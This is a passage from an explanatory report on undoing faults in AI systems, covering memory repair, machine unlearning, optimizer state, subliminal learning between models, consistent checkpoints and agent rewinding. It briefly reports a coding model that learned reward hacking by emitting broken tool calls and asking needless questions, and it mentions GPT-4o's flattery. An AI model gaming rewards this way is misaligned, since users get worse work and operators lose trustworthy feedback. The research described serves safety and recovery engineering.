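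An operator can try to replace the affected records instead of deleting every derived record. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. The memory has to record which items went into each summary, stored tool result or learned procedure. When somebody deletes or corrects a source, the program follows these links and immediately takes every dependent record out of service. It then builds replacements from sources that are still valid, tests them, and puts a replacement into service only if the repaired records it depends on have also passed.

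The operator may not want to pay for every repair. The program therefore gives each record i a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ, and chooses the set of repairs that maximizes

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ).

The number λ sets how much weight the program gives to the resources a record uses. If the program chooses a record, it must also choose every record that one depends on, so it may skip a customer profile that uses few resources itself but depends on a summary that uses many.

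Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records in service after a change. MemoRepair left none, because it is designed to withdraw everything that the links lead to. It then replaced 45.1% of the repairable records after corrections in one set of tests and 33.1% in the other. After deletions, it replaced only 22.4% and 5.1%. Attempting every possible repair did little better, replacing at most 48.8%, and used 1.3 to 1.8 times the resources.

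Deletion does worse than correction because many derived records can't be rebuilt without their source, and a correction supplies a new one. Where it can, the retailer should therefore replace a false note with a true one, such as "not entitled to a refund under the policy".

The method also depends heavily on complete links, because one missing link hides every record further down the chain. When Zhao, Dai and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected records stayed in service, and when they removed 5%, the share rose to 61.8%.

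Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, follow similar links but keep the old records and label them. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, their program marks the Sydney address as superseded. It marks claims based on that address as needing verification, and decisions based on those claims as useful only for history. Before answering a question, the program checks whether it assumes something that is no longer true.

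On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. Following the links contributed little to this result. Removing that step raised PACMI's errors from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057), whereas removing the check on the question cut its accuracy from 99% to 83%. Each test case had only six old memories, and the model could read five entries at once, so it usually saw the new information anyway. Wang and colleagues also supplied the correct links by hand, which a retailer could not do for thousands of notes.

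The test gives better evidence for keeping old records. A method that had a model rewrite outdated memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI. Similarly, a retailer that overwrites a customer's old address can't tell them where last month's parcel was sent.

Other evidence suggests that derived records matter more over a longer period. Lin and colleagues describe a study of an agent that repeatedly learned new skills from its earlier ones. Removing the initial harmful skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Also removing all the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

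### Restore or repair on Friday

The retailer can restore Sunday's memory or repair the memory it has on Friday.

| | Restore Sunday's snapshot | Repair the affected records |
|---|---|---|
| B's false entitlements | Gone | Gone if somebody identifies them |
| Summaries based on them | Gone | Withdrawn if the memory recorded the links |
| Wednesday's change of address | Lost | Kept, though perhaps not in every summary |
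| Record of refunds that B paid | Lost | Kept |
| Likely mistake afterwards | A pays a refund twice | A acts on a false note that the repair missed |

With an event log, the retailer can combine the two. It restores Sunday's snapshot and then replays the week's events that didn't depend on B's judgement, such as address changes customers entered in a form and payments in the shop's ledger. Model A then writes new notes from the week's conversations. This keeps most of the good data and doesn't require a complete set of links between B's notes.

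But the conversations contain B's promises, so if A reads that the assistant told a customer she was entitled to a refund, A may write the same false note again. The retailer could hide B's replies from A, but then A would have no record of the promise when the customer mentions it. A better note would record that, on Tuesday, the assistant wrongly promised the customer a refund. Like a reversing entry, this corrects the mistake and preserves what happened.

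The choice then depends on whether the retailer can find the false notes. If B misread one clause of the policy and always used the same phrase, a text search might find them all, and repair would lose the least. But suppose a supervisor reads 200 of the week's 5,000 notes and finds 12 false entitlements, each worded differently. The week's notes then probably contain about 300, and nobody has a list of the rest, so the retailer should restore the snapshot and rebuild the week from the log.

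## Undoing what a model has learned in its weights

So far, the retailer's models have kept the same weights while they worked. What model B learned from Monday to Friday went into notes, which the retailer could search, correct or rebuild. Suppose instead that the retailer trains its model further every night on that day's conversations. The weights are then affected by both Tuesday's unjustified refunds and what the model learned on Wednesday about a new range of shoes. Premise 4 requires the retailer to remove the effect of the refunds and keep what the model learned about the shoes, but the weights don't store these as separate entries that the retailer could delete.

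A retailer that saved a checkpoint of its model on Monday night can restore it exactly. Doing so removes the bad lesson along with everything else the model has learned since then. Removing one lesson while keeping later ones is a different operation, for reasons we can see even in a model with a single weight.

### One weight and two examples

Suppose the model's only weight, w, starts at 0, and each training example x moves it halfway towards x:

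w ← w + 0.5 × (x − w).

The first example, x = 4, is bad, and the second, x = 8, is good. The bad example adds 2 to w. The good one then adds half of 8 − 2, which is 3, so w ends at 5.

| What the engineer does | Final value of w |
|---|---|
| Leaves the model alone | 5 |
| Restores the checkpoint from before the bad example | 0 |
| Subtracts the recorded bad update of 2 | 3 |
| Trains again without the bad example | 4 |

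Restoring the checkpoint loses the good example. Subtracting the bad update keeps some of the good example's effect but gives the wrong value, because the second update depended on the first. The bad update raised the weight from 0 to 2, and the good example then added 3, giving 5. Without the bad update, the good example would have added 4, giving 4. The bad update therefore raised the final value by only 1, so subtracting 2 removes too much.

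Most store credit entries don't depend on earlier ones, so a €30 purchase takes €30 off any balance. In training, each update depends on the updates before it, much as a percentage bonus depends on the current balance.

In this small case, an engineer can work out the right correction. Each later training example halves what remains of the bad update, so after k of them the amount to subtract is 2 × 0.5ᵏ. But nobody could have stored that amount as an undo step when the bad update was made, because it depends on what came later. A language model has no such formula, because it has billions of weights and each update depends on all of them in a complicated way. In general, engineers can find out what the later updates would have been without the bad one only by computing them again.

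### Separate models for separate data

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. Researchers usually judge the result against a model trained from scratch without that data. Retraining from scratch meets this standard by definition, but it takes about as much compute as the original training.

In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the retraining needed to remove an example. Engineers split the data into shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' outputs. Within a shard, they add the data in slices and save a checkpoint before adding each slice. To remove an example, they go back to the checkpoint before its slice and retrain that one model from there. The other models weren't trained on the example, so they can stay as they are.

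SISA works well for removing one example but less well for removing many. With ten shards, removing 20 randomly scattered examples affects about nine of the ten models on average. Stewart (2026) also objects in *Form and Function* that SISA makes models less useful and requires the operator to keep the training data. For a language model, the operator would also have to run ten models to answer each customer, and each would have learned from only a tenth of the data.

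### Replaying a training run exactly

Another method is replay, which is also used in event sourcing. In *Unlearning at Scale* (2025, revised 2026), Abdullah X trains a single model but logs how the training proceeded, so that a program can later repeat it without selected examples.

Training software feeds examples to a model in small batches. For each one, Abdullah X's program writes a 32-byte record:

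| Content of the record | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Short tag to check which examples the batch contained, and in what order | 8 |
| Seed from which the program generates its random numbers | 8 |
| Learning rate, which sets how far the weights move | 4 |
| Number of the training step | 4 |
| Batch length | 2 |
| Markers, such as the end of a step | 2 |
| Checksum to detect damage to the record | 4 |

A separate file lists the examples' identifiers in order, and neither file contains their text. In the largest test, the two files together took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

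To remove examples, the program loads the last checkpoint saved before the first of them was used. It then repeats the training with the same data order, random numbers and learning rates, but replaces each removed example with a dummy text that has no effect on the weights. The operator can therefore delete the original text before the replay starts.

The replayed weights and optimizer state, which is the information the training program keeps from earlier updates, matched those from a separate reference run bit for bit. Abdullah X obtained this result on Pythia 160M with four different patterns of removed examples, on Llama 3.2 1B with 400 of its 4,000 examples removed, and on Pythia 2.8B with a random 5% removed. In the Pythia 2.8B test, all 2,775,208,960 numbers matched. The reference run used largely the same code as the replay, though, so a mistake in that code could have affected both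 without causing a mismatch.

This precision requires strict conditions. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and that difference affects every later update. For each test, Abdullah X fixed the software versions and settings and ran the original training and the replay on a single graphics processor (GPU) of the same type. Developers train the largest models on thousands of processors that exchange results, and the paper does not show that exact replay works on such systems.

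The retailer also needs to have kept the log and a suitable checkpoint from the start. Nobody can reconstruct them for a model someone else has already trained.

"The model trained without these examples" can also describe more than one model. Abdullah X removed examples from the training data for Pythia 160M and packed the remaining ones into new, full batches. In all four tests, the resulting weights differed from the replayed ones, even though both models had learned from the same remaining examples. An operator who promises exact removal therefore has to say which calculation the result should match.

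### How much training to repeat

The cost depends on where the first bad example comes. If a run uses T examples once each and m of them, scattered at random, are bad, the first bad one comes on average at position

(T + 1) / (m + 1).

The m bad examples leave m + 1 gaps, including those at the start and end, and all the gaps have the same average length. The table assumes 4,000 examples and a checkpoint just before the first bad one.

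| Bad examples | Average position of the first | Share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 20 | 191 | 95.3% |
| 400 | 10 | 99.8% |

With 400 bad examples, restarting from the checkpoint saves almost no training. It saves even less if the model trains on the data several times, as Abdullah X's Llama model did. In a run of five passes, even a single bad example appears in the first pass, so engineers must repeat about 90% of the training on average. Replaying the Pythia 2.8B run without a random 5% of the data took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

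The retailer's case is much easier because all the bad conversations come from one week. The retailer can restore Sunday's checkpoint and repeat only that week's nightly training, no matter how the bad conversations are spread over the five days. In one of Abdullah X's tests, the removed examples all came late in the run, and the replay repeated only 41% of the steps. Exact removal can therefore be practical for recent faults if the retailer has kept the conversations and the log.

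The retailer still has to find the bad conversations. If 300 of them contain false entitlements and it removes only 250, the replay will be just as exact, but the model will still learn the same thing from the other 50. Bit-for-bit agreement is evidence about the calculation, not about how the model will behave. In the Llama test, scores on questions about the removed examples hardly changed. Abdullah X draws no conclusion from this because the experiment lacked the necessary comparisons. The model may have learned little about those examples in the first place.

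### Training a model to forget

Operators who can't repeat the training can try to suppress what the existing model learned. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training objective on the unwanted examples, so that the model gets worse at them.

In the one-weight model, gradient ascent moves w away from the right value, 4. One backward step takes it from 5 to 5.5, and the next takes it to 6.25. The method makes the model bad at the example, whereas a model that never saw the example might be fairly good at it.

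The result also depends on the order of the original training. If the good example had come first, w would have gone to 4 and stayed there, because the bad example would have moved it by half of 4 − 4, which is zero. Gradient ascent would then also leave w at 4, which is correct. With the bad example first, the same removal method gives 5.5, then 6.25 and so on, and the distance from 4 grows by half with each step.

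Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove a similar result for larger linear models. If engineers train two models on the same data in opposite orders and then apply gradient ascent to both on the examples to be forgotten, the difference between their predictions eventually grows exponentially, so at most one can end up behaving like a model that never saw those examples. The proof covers gradient ascent, one of the methods that use only the examples to be forgotten. It does not apply to replay, which uses the training history and the remaining data.

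Yu and colleagues found the same dependence on order in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests, varying whether the refusals came first, second, third or fourth. Then they applied the same methods to make the models forget the refusals. For the largest models, the effect on mathematical accuracy differed by more than 20 points depending on the training order.

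Forgetting was slowest in nearly every case when the refusals had come last. This is a disadvantage for an operator who notices a fault quickly, because the faulty behavior is then the most recent thing the model has learned. But that operator is also the most likely to have a checkpoint from shortly before the fault.

In another test, Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answer, then removed one. In four of six training orders, the other wording survived. Likewise, the retailer's model might stop telling customers that they are "entitled to a refund" but still offer to return their money.

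### Whether the lesson comes back

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether models lose what they seem to forget. They applied several unlearning methods to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, and then briefly trained it again. The table gives its accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning, and after further training.

| Method | Data to forget | Data to keep |
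|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate learning rate | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, six times that learning rate | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Changing mainly the most relevant weights | 78.9% → 37.8% → 46.9% | 65.5% → 55.9% → 58.3% |

In the first row, the model seemed to have forgotten nearly everything, but brief training on the supposedly forgotten data brought its accuracy back. Accuracy on the data to keep also rose, from 6.2% to 65.0%. The further training did not include that data, so the model could not simply have learned it again, and most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

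In the second row, the forgotten data didn't come back, but the model had become useless for everything else. Xu and colleagues could tell the two cases apart before the further training by measuring how far the model's internal activity had moved from the original. The average distance was about 12 in the recoverable case and 133 in the other. An operator could use this measurement as a warning, since low accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

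Xu and colleagues call the result in the third row "seemingly irreversible" and comparatively targeted. But this was an easier test, because the further training used only data the model was meant to keep. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forgotten data was enough to restore performance. The model in the third row still answered more than a third of the questions it was supposed to forget, and lost some accuracy on everything else.

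Later work has not removed this doubt. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), recent studies consistently find that models still leak information they were trained to forget, for example when someone rephrases or translates a question.

A retailer that trains its model every night might restore a suppressed lesson by accident. Xu and colleagues point to earlier studies in which a little training on unrelated data brought back supposedly forgotten knowledge. Knight Capital's unused Power Peg code similarly became active again after a change made for another purpose, but engineers can't search a model's weights for a suppressed lesson as they could have searched that code.

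Suppression may still be useful for a few days while the retailer prepares a replay, just as OpenAI's change to the system prompt was useful in April 2025. The retailer should then replace the suppressed model with the replayed one and not continue training from the suppressed model.

### Restoring the optimizer along with the weights

If the retailer only wants the model to answer customers, restoring Sunday's weights is enough. To continue training from them, it also has to restore the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns errors into updates. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps running averages of the direction and size of earlier updates for each weight, and uses them to decide how far to move that weight next.

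A bad example can still affect a model after its weights are restored if the optimizer is not restored too. In the one-weight model, suppose the optimizer adds half of the previous update to each new one. The bad example moves w from 0 to 2, and the optimizer stores that update of 2. An engineer then restores w to 0 but forgets to restore the optimizer. When the good example arrives, the program adds the usual 4 plus half of the stored 2, so w becomes 5 instead of the 4 it would have reached if the engineer had restored both.

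Stewart studied this with a different optimizer, online L-BFGS, which keeps a short record of recent changes in the weights and in the slope of the error. He simulated a stream of training data, removed five examples by various methods, and measured how far each model then was from one that had never seen them. Added up over all later steps, this distance was about 56 million (in the units of his measure) when he corrected only the weights, and 17 million when he did nothing. Correcting only the weights did worse because it left them inconsistent with the optimizer's record.

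Clearing the record did somewhat better than doing nothing. Replaying the complete history without the five examples gave no error, as did replaying only a recent stretch if it contained all the removed examples. If it didn't contain them all, their influence often remained, because they had already affected later weights and, through those weights, later entries in the record.

The size of this effect may not carry over to language models. Stewart used small artificial problems with a single best solution, and L-BFGS is not the usual optimizer for training language models. In some of his other tests, correcting only the weights was slightly better than doing nothing. But the same mechanism applies to any optimizer that stores information from earlier steps, so a checkpoint meant for further training should contain the optimizer state as well as the weights, and the operator should restore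 them together.

### Training again from the same base

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Fastino Labs, describes a system that largely avoids the problem of undoing updates. A large language model improves a smaller one by examining its mistakes, assembling training data and running the training. The smaller model is always retrained from the same base model rather than from an earlier improved version.

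When every training run starts from the base model, the training data works like an event log, and the weights are a record derived from it. To remove a lesson, engineers delete its examples and train again, with no earlier updates to undo. The result may differ slightly from the earlier weights unless they also control the randomness in training, so it still makes sense to keep each checkpoint. This approach is practical for models with up to 8 billion weights, which the system trains in 2 to 30 minutes, but a developer could not repeat months of training on a large model for every correction.

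The system accepts a new model only if the model does well on the old version's failures and gets no more than two answers wrong on a set of questions that the old version answered correctly. The new model also has to pass the tests used for the previous checkpoint, so that a new fix doesn't undo the last one.

On CLINC150, a public set of user requests that a model must sort by purpose, the first round of training raised accuracy from 84.9% to 99.3%. The second lowered it to 98.5%, and the system went back to the version from the first round. The system reverts after any drop, so it will sometimes reject a harmless change. In a test with 500 questions, that drop would mean only about four more errors, which could be chance. Rejecting a good update does little harm here, since the system can train another within minutes.

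Atreja and colleagues also simulated a stream of user data in which the share of misleading examples rose from 15% to 40%. On mathematical questions, their system improved from 75.9% to 81.2%, while a model trained on all the data fell from 71.6% to 64.7%. Their system kept the previous version whenever a new one did worse, so its score could not fall. Rollback explains only part of the difference, because the system also filtered out misleading examples. These figures come from public test questions, not from a model that a business's customers were using.

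### A product that learns from its users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model, Composer, on live use and produces a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, a tutorial site, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current checkpoint and turns their reactions, such as whether they kept an edit, into rewards. It then updates the weights and tests the new checkpoint for regressions, partly with its own collection of tests, CursorBench, before releasing it. The site's description includes no step for rolling back a checkpoint after release.

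According to the developer news site daily.dev, users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned ways to get higher rewards without doing better work. It sometimes produced broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, or put off an edit by asking unnecessary questions. An operator might well want to remove these habits while keeping the improvements from the same training.

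Frequent updates make a bad one harder to undo. OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within two days. A product that releases a checkpoint every five hours would release nine or ten in that time. Going back to the last good checkpoint would discard everything the model had learned since, and removing only the bad update would mean recomputing every update after it.

Even a complete training log would not fully solve this, for the same reason that the retailer can't replay its customers' conversations with model B as if model A had answered. A replay could leave out the bad reactions, but the rest would still be reactions to checkpoints that would not have existed without the bad ones.

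A test before each release can also miss slow deterioration. If each checkpoint scores half a point lower than the last and the operator allows drops of that size, the score falls five points over ten checkpoints, or about two days. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, as well as with the current one, would catch this.

### Lessons that pass to other models

By the time the retailer removes something a model has learned, another model may have learned it too. Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. If model B wrote training examples for model C, rolling back B does not change C.

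One might hope to prevent this by checking the examples for false entitlements. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from teacher to student through text that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by telling it in a system prompt to love cats.
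2. They have it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. They train the student on these requests and answers.
4. They ask the student about cats.

Subliminal learning has occurred if the student now also favours cats. A person reading the number sequences would find no mention of them.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the original result as applying when teacher and student share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* more cautiously says that researchers see the effect most consistently in that case. One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), is that a trait shifts the teacher's choice of numbers in a way that depends on the teacher's internal structure. On this account, the shift can produce the same trait in the student only if the student's structure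 is similar, which requires both models to have started from nearly the same weights.

This condition protects a retailer that trains one company's model on text written by another's, at least against this hidden route. It doesn't help much with successive versions of the same model, which often share a base. If A and B share a base, the retailer should be wary of training A to read B's notes, because A might learn to grant refunds as freely as B does, even from notes that don't mention refunds.

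None of these studies tested refund policies, and most of the traits were simple preferences for an animal or a colour. How strongly a student picks up a trait also varies widely from one animal to another. The experiments therefore show that a filter on the content of training data can fail, but not how often it would fail for a business.

Testing the student is also difficult. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can become more likely to show a trait related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait. A student whose teacher preferred emerald might come to prefer another colour, and a test that asked only about emerald would miss this. The retailer might likewise find that model C follows the refund policy but fail to notice that it has started giving away discounts.

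The retailer therefore needs to record which model wrote each set of training data and which models later trained on it. If it finds on Friday that B was faulty, it can identify C, restore C's checkpoint from before it trained on B's text, and repeat the later training without that text.

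## Restoring several stores to the same moment

On Friday the retailer may have to restore its model, prompt, notes and search index, each from its own old versions or backups. Even if every restore succeeds, the assistant can still make mistakes if the parts come from different days. Premise 5 requires the restored parts to fit together.

tianpan.co's *Point-in-Time Restore for Systems That Learn* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, compares this to a database spread over several disks. Engineers put such disks in a "consistency group" and copy them together. The retailer can't do quite the same, since its supplier runs the model and a bank moves the money. Research on distributed systems, in which separate programs work together by exchanging messages, gives a more exact account of what it needs.

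### Which checkpoints belong together

Suppose the assistant and the shop's payment program each save their own checkpoints. At 10:00 the assistant sends the payment program a request to refund €40, and the program pays it. Later both programs crash, and engineers restore each one from a checkpoint.

| Assistant's checkpoint | Payment program's checkpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:55, before the request | 9:58, before the request | Consistent; neither has a record of the request |
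| 10:05, after it | 10:03, after it | Consistent; both have a record of it |
| 10:05, after it | 9:58, before it | Consistent, but somebody must deliver the request again |
| 9:55, before it | 10:03, after it | Inconsistent; the assistant may ask for a second refund |

A set of checkpoints is consistent if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. The third row meets this condition because the request had been sent but not yet delivered, and the system could have been in that state. The fourth row describes a state that could never have occurred. The checkpoints don't have to share a clock time, so "the same moment" in premise 5 is stricter than necessary.

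Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) gives this definition and a method for saving a consistent set while the programs keep running. One program saves its state and immediately sends a marker to the other. The other saves its own state when the marker arrives, before it handles any later message, and sends a marker back. Since messages arrive in the order they were sent, nothing the first program sent after its checkpoint can appear in the second program's checkpoint. After saving its state, the first program also saves any messages that arrive before the returning marker, because they were still on their way when it saved its state.

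More simply, a retailer can stop accepting messages for a minute late on Sunday night, let open requests finish, and save everything.

### The domino effect

If programs save checkpoints on their own schedules, there may be no recent set that fits together. Suppose the assistant and the payment program both start at 9:00 and then do the following:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:10 | Payment program sends message 1 to the assistant |
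| 9:20 | Assistant saves a checkpoint |
| 9:30 | Assistant sends message 2 to the payment program |
| 9:40 | Payment program saves a checkpoint |
| 9:50 | Payment program sends message 3 to the assistant |
| 10:00 | Assistant saves a checkpoint |
| 10:10 | Assistant sends message 4 to the payment program |
| 10:20 | Payment program saves a checkpoint |

At 10:30 the assistant crashes, and engineers restore its checkpoint from 10:00. That checkpoint has no record of sending message 4, which the payment program has received, so the payment program must go back to 9:40. Its 9:40 checkpoint has no record of sending message 3, so the assistant must go back to 9:20. That removes the assistant's record of sending message 2, so the payment program must go back to 9:00, and the assistant must then do the same because of message 1. This chain of rollbacks is called the domino effect, and it leaves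 the programs unable to use any of the four checkpoints they saved.

*A survey of rollback-recovery protocols in message-passing systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two families of methods. In the first, programs rely on checkpoints alone, whether or not they coordinate them. In the second, they also log events whose outcome they couldn't predict, such as the arrival of a message. A program can restore an old checkpoint and replay the log to catch up with the others, as in event sourcing.

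These methods were designed for crashes. *Rollback Recovery Methods* (Gribble, 2004), a set of lecture slides based on the survey, uses a "fail-stop" model, in which a faulty program stops. After a crash, engineers want the latest consistent set. The retailer's fault wrote bad data for five days, so the latest consistent set contains that data, and the retailer needs one from before Monday. The retailer therefore has to keep complete sets for as long as it keeps the old model.

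The retailer also faces a small version of the domino effect, because a memory restored to Sunday doesn't match Friday's payment ledger. If the retailer restored the ledger to Sunday as well, it would no longer match the bank's records of the transfers, which the bank won't delete. The retailer should therefore leave the ledger alone and update the memory from it.

### GitHub, 21 October 2018

In October 2018, GitHub, which hosts software projects, had to reconcile two copies of its data that had briefly diverged. During maintenance on 21 October, its main East Coast data centre lost its connection to the company's East Coast network hub for 43 seconds. This led to 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018).

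GitHub's databases normally accepted changes, or writes, on the East Coast and copied them to the West Coast. When the connection between the coasts broke, the program that sets which servers accept writes switched to those on the West Coast. Applications began writing there as soon as the connection returned. But the East Coast servers held several seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast, so each coast had data the other lacked.

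By the time GitHub's engineers were trying to move the databases back to the East Coast, the West Coast databases had accepted writes for nearly 40 minutes. Discarding those writes would have allowed a quick return. Staying on the West Coast would have left applications in the East too slow, because every write had to cross the country. The engineers decided to restore the East Coast databases from backups, copy the West Coast writes into them, and then switch back. GitHub calls this "failing-forward" and says it put the integrity of users' data ahead of a quick recovery.

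The repair took most of the next day:

- By 00:41 UTC, less than two hours after the break, engineers had started the restores. The backups held several terabytes in remote storage, so copying and loading them took hours.
- At 11:12 the East Coast was accepting all writes again. However, dozens of the copies that served readers were hours behind, so users could see old data.
- At 16:24 the databases were back in their original arrangement.
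- At 23:03 GitHub finished the work it had postponed, which included more than five million notifications to other systems. It had dropped about 200,000 of these because they had expired.

GitHub still had to reconcile the few seconds of East Coast writes that had not been replicated. It gives no total, but says that one of its busiest database clusters had 954. Its engineers saved the logs of the writes and began working out which they could merge automatically and which they would have to ask users about. Users had already repeated some of these writes.

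Discarding the West Coast's writes might also have caused a mismatch between GitHub's databases and its stored code. The databases held records such as issues and pull requests (proposed changes to code), while GitHub stored the code itself elsewhere. Restoring only the databases would presumably have left some code on the servers without a database record of its upload.

GitHub's engineers had a complete log of writes and had to merge only a few seconds' worth by hand. The retailer has five days of notes, and a program can't identify the false ones.

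### What has to match in an AI system

An AI system has more parts that can get out of step, and several of them raise no error when they do.

| Part | What it has to fit | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The prompt and the serving software | Model A follows a prompt that engineers wrote for B |
| Prompt | The tools | The prompt names a tool that no longer exists |
| Tools | The prompt and the shop's other programs | The model sends cents to a tool that expects euros |
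| Notes | The ledger and other business records | The assistant pays a refund twice |
| Search index | The notes and the embedding model | The search misses restored notes |
| Session history | The notes and unfinished tasks | The assistant continues from a promise that the retailer has withdrawn |
| Cached computation | The session history and the weights | The model still uses text that the program has deleted |

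Tools are easy to overlook because their names may stay the same when their behavior changes. tianpan.co's *The Rollback That Couldn't* (2026) gives the example of a search tool that accepted approximate matches last week and accepts only exact ones this week. The old prompt still calls it correctly but gets fewer results. Even rewording a tool's description can change how often a model chooses it.

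Some records should not be rolled back at all. Suppose a supervisor approves one refund of €200 on Tuesday and the assistant pays it. If engineers then restore the assistant to a moment between the approval and the payment, the approval looks unused, and the assistant may pay again. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore recommend keeping active approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent can't modify. Permissions should not be rolled back either. *Always-On Agents* counts credentials and permissions as part of an agent's lasting state. But if the retailer withdrew the assistant's access to a customer database on Wednesday, restoring Sunday's state shouldn't bring that access back.

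### What a rewind leaves behind

Tools for building agents often restore only one of these parts. Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind a session, meaning one conversation and the data attached to it, to an earlier request. Su and colleagues point out that, according to the kit's documentation, rewinding doesn't restore data kept for the user or the whole application, or anything in outside systems. If a customer gives a wrong address and the program saves it to her user profile, rewinding the conversation removes her message but leaves the address in her profile, where the next conversation will use it.

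Deleting text from a conversation may not stop a language model from using it. The model computes numbers called keys and values for each token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. The server can store these numbers in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for the next message. If the program deletes part of the conversation but continues with the old cache, the model still uses the keys and values computed from the deleted text.

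Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether keeping the old cache after deleting part of a conversation changes what an agent does. In each test, an agent had to deliver a sensitive file to an approved recipient. The program had deleted a discarded part of the agent's work that named a different recipient, and the researchers checked that the wrong name did not appear in the new request. They then ran the same request twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the remaining conversation.

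The agent sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. In every case, the old cache had the same effect as leaving the deleted text in the conversation. When Zhang and Yang replaced the wrong name in the cached text with neutral words of the same length, all 25 errors disappeared. This rules out the cache's extra length as the cause of the errors.

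The 63 cases covered seven models with 3.8 to 36 billion weights. Two models failed in all nine of their cases and three in none, and larger models were not consistently safer. Zhang and Yang planted the misleading text, so the figure does not estimate how often agents fail in normal use. The agents still failed in 7 of the 21 cases in which the text stated a recipient without giving a command.

The fault occurs only if a program keeps using the same cache after a rollback. Some servers avoid it by reusing cached numbers only for text in the new request. An operator that rents a model may be unable to find out which kind of server its supplier uses. Zhang and Yang also triggered the rollback through LangGraph, a framework for building agents, using its built-in function for returning to an earlier point. The function restored the conversation correctly, but the old cache still changed the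 decision in 25 of 45 cases.

An ordinary log would probably not reveal the cause. Shah and Kathrotia simulated 240 runs of an agent and planted faults in half of them, including old caches and reused approvals. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7% of the faults, while a log that also recorded what moved between the stores and which cache belonged to which snapshot exposed 98.3%. The 98.3% figure is inflated because the researchers planted the kinds of faults that they had designed their log to catch.

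### Restoring an agent's context and files together

*AgentRewind* provides the best evidence on the downsides of a partial restore. Before the model decides on each step, the system saves the agent's context together with the files in its working directory, so the two match in every checkpoint. An agent that gets stuck chooses a checkpoint to return to and writes a short lesson to take with it.

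The developers tested it on 82 software-engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program could check. After each attempt, the agent learned which requirement it had failed first. They also switched off parts of the system one at a time. All the tests used GPT-5.4.

| What the agent restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it continued from where it was | 62.2% |
| Context and files, with a lesson | 87.8% |
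| Files only, with a lesson | 65.9% |
| Context and files, without a lesson | 51.2% |
| Context only, with a lesson | 43.9% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than restoring nothing. The agent's context then described the files as they had been, while the files still contained the changes it had abandoned. The retailer would create the same kind of mismatch if it restored Sunday's notes but left the week's half-finished orders as they were.

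The small differences in the table mean little. In the main comparison, results differed across the three runs for about a quarter of the combinations of task, model and method, and 65.9% is only three tasks more than 62.2%. The developers also wrote the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks by other researchers, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Agents that restarted from the beginning with lessons from earlier attempts completed only 70.8%.

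One task shows why restarting can fail. An agent had to repair a program that reads astronomical images, then catalogue a set of test files, six of them deliberately damaged, without changing any. An agent that continued after overwriting the damaged files couldn't recreate them exactly. An agent that restarted got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and failed in all 26 further attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it made the catalogue, restoring the files and keeping the repairs.

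AgentRewind can't undo network requests or changes in other services. It also relies on outside tests to signal problems to the agent. The retailer's assistant had no such test for its notes, and nobody noticed the false entitlements until Friday.

### Keeping a lesson from the failure

In the AgentRewind tests, restoring everything without a lesson also did worse than restoring nothing. A model that returns to the same state with the same information is likely to make the same mistake, so complete reversion is not the goal for an agent trying to finish a task.

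A lesson kept after a rollback can make the restored parts inconsistent again. Suppose an agent finds that a program crashes on empty dates, fixes it, and later returns to a checkpoint from before the fix. The lesson "the program crashes on empty dates" is still true, but "I have fixed the program" is now false because the restored files don't contain the fix.

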